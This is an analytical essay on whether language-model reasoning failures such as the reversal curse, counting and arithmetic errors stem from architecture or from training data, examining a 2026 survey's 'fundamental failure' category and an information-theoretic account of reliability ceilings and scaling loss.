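The reversal curse, a model's failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", shows signs of both kinds of limit. Training on text in both directions fixes it, which suggests that the cause is missing data. But Song, Han and Goodman report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) that later work found the problem doesn't affect BERT, an older kind of transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. This suggests that the cause is in the model's design.

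The best reply is that a cause is whatever makes the difference in a stated comparison. In the inherited disorder phenylketonuria, for example, ordinary amounts of one amino acid in food damage the brain. Genes make the difference between illness and health among people on an ordinary diet, while diet makes the difference among people with the faulty genes. Doctors can prescribe a diet without deciding which is the real cause.

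Invented scores show the same pattern for the reversal curse:

| Model | Facts stated in one order | Facts stated in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only earlier text | 0% | 95% |
| Uses text on both sides | 95% | 95% |

Starting from the failure at the top left, changing the data adds 95 points, changing the design adds 95 points, and changing both also adds 95 points. Each comparison has a clear answer, but the separate effects add up to 190 points while the total improvement is 95, so there is no natural way to divide the credit between data and design.

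BERT differs from GPT models both in which tokens it can draw on and in what training rewards it for predicting. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to change the two separately. Song and colleagues cite work attributing the reversal curse to the one-directional training objective. That objective is neither part of the architecture nor a shortage of data, so the explanation doesn't fit a simple choice between design and experience.

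The argument also fails for some cases. Suppose the top-right score were 0% whatever the data, as it would be with the Tarn tokeniser. Only a change of design would then remove the failure. The limit would be structural for that kind of training, even though experience also shaped the model, because no difference in experience would affect the result. In the actual table, data can fix the failure, so it is an acquisition limit for models that use only earlier text, and neither label depends on finding a single cause.

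### Failures that a survey calls fundamental

Song and colleagues try to sort a large literature on reasoning failures. They call a failure "fundamental" if it is usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models and appears across many tasks. They distinguish these failures from limitations in particular fields of application and from a lack of robustness, where small changes in the question upset the answer.

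The definition combines the source of a failure with its breadth, but a failure often meets one criterion without the other. A bias in human writing can affect every task a model performs even if the architecture has no fault, while a flaw in the tokeniser may affect only one obscure programming language. The causes and repairs that Song and colleagues collect show how mixed their category is.

| "Fundamental" failure | Causes they cite | Repairs they cite |
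|---|---|---|
| Cognitive biases | Biased text, the order in which transformers can use tokens, biased human raters | Better training data, changes to training, prompts |
| Reversal curse | One-directional training objective | Training text in both directions |
| Counting | Tokenisation, encoding of positions, training data | Fine-tuning and longer reasoning, with only partial success |
| Arithmetic | Reliance on rough rules, limited numerical precision | Worked examples, digits in reverse order |

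Only some of these causes lie in the architecture, and the repairs for every failure in the table include more or different training. Song and colleagues also classify a poor grasp of everyday physics, such as the size and weight of objects, as fundamental. They attribute it to learning from text without physical experience, yet one remedy they list is fine-tuning on text about physical properties. If that fine-tuning works, the failure is an acquisition limit.

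Their wording allows for this: they write that fundamental failures are "usually" intrinsic to architectures, and elsewhere they mention training as well. They also warn that biases often return in new contexts after a repair. That is a good reason to test repairs widely, but it doesn't show that the architecture is at fault, since the repair may have covered too few contexts. The breadth of a failure helps a developer decide what to work on first, but to judge whether the failure is structural, the developer needs to know which changes have removed it and which have not.

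### A closable part and a permanent floor

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a mathematical line between errors that more information can remove and errors that nothing can. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the correct output. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone has seen the prompt, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the part of it that the prompt removes. The highest reliability that any model can reach is

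$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}, \qquad 1-R^* = \delta_r+\delta_u$$

The closable part, δᵣ, comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, such as a relevant file. The permanent floor, δᵤ, comes from matters of taste with no settled answer.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely outputs, or 4 bits of uncertainty. The prompt narrows them to four, which removes 2 bits, so *R*\* = 0.5. A missing file would narrow the four to two, which removes 1 more bit, so δᵣ is 1/4. The choice between the last two depends on the reader's taste, so δᵤ is also 1/4. Adding the file to the prompt raises the ceiling to 0.75, where it stays.

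This line is sharper than the survey's, but it separates different things. The floor belongs to the task and is the same for every architecture, so it can't be a structural limit of a model. The closable part isn't the same as an acquisition limit either, because the ceiling describes what the prompt determines, while an acquisition limit concerns what the model has learned. A stranger's date of birth has one correct value, so a question about it has a ceiling of 1, but a model that never saw the date in training still fails. Majumdar includes missing world knowledge in the closable part, but a model can also carry such knowledge in its weights.

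The floor also depends on how answers are marked. Majumdar counts two correct programs with different variable names as equivalent if they pass the same tests, so a fully specified programming task has a ceiling of 1 even though many answers are possible. Poetry could also have a ceiling of 1 if a marker accepted any competent poem. It is also not always clear which information is unavailable. Majumdar treats a user's preferences in style as something a prompt could supply and aesthetic judgement as something it could not, but asking the reader a few questions might let a prompt supply some of that judgement too.

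As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the five best scores lie close together. The top scores on these benchmarks are nearly perfect in mathematics, but most are well below the maximum in writing. This fits a lower ceiling for writing, but leading models trained on similar data could also score alike because they share the same weaknesses.

Another part of the paper comes closer to the distinction between structural and acquisition limits. Majumdar derives a formula for a model's average loss:

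$$L(N,D) = H(Y\mid X) + \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},\ \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters except *X* and *Y* are constants. The first term is uncertainty that no model can remove. The next is the error from having too few weights, and the last is the error from having too little data. Because the formula takes the larger of these two errors, it implies that past a definite point, more data of the same kind stops helping and only a larger model can reduce the error.

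Suppose the error from size is 0.10 and the error from data is 0.20. With β = 0.366, an estimate that Majumdar cites, each doubling of the data multiplies the error from data by 0.776. After three doublings it is 0.093, below the error from size, and more data brings practically no gain. This sharp cutoff comes from taking the larger of the two errors as the total, a rule Majumdar derives from assumptions about how patterns are distributed across tasks. The formula that researchers have fitted to real training runs adds the two errors instead. The total then falls from 0.30 to 0.19 after three doublings and to 0.17 after a fourth, so the benefit of more data shrinks gradually but never reaches zero.
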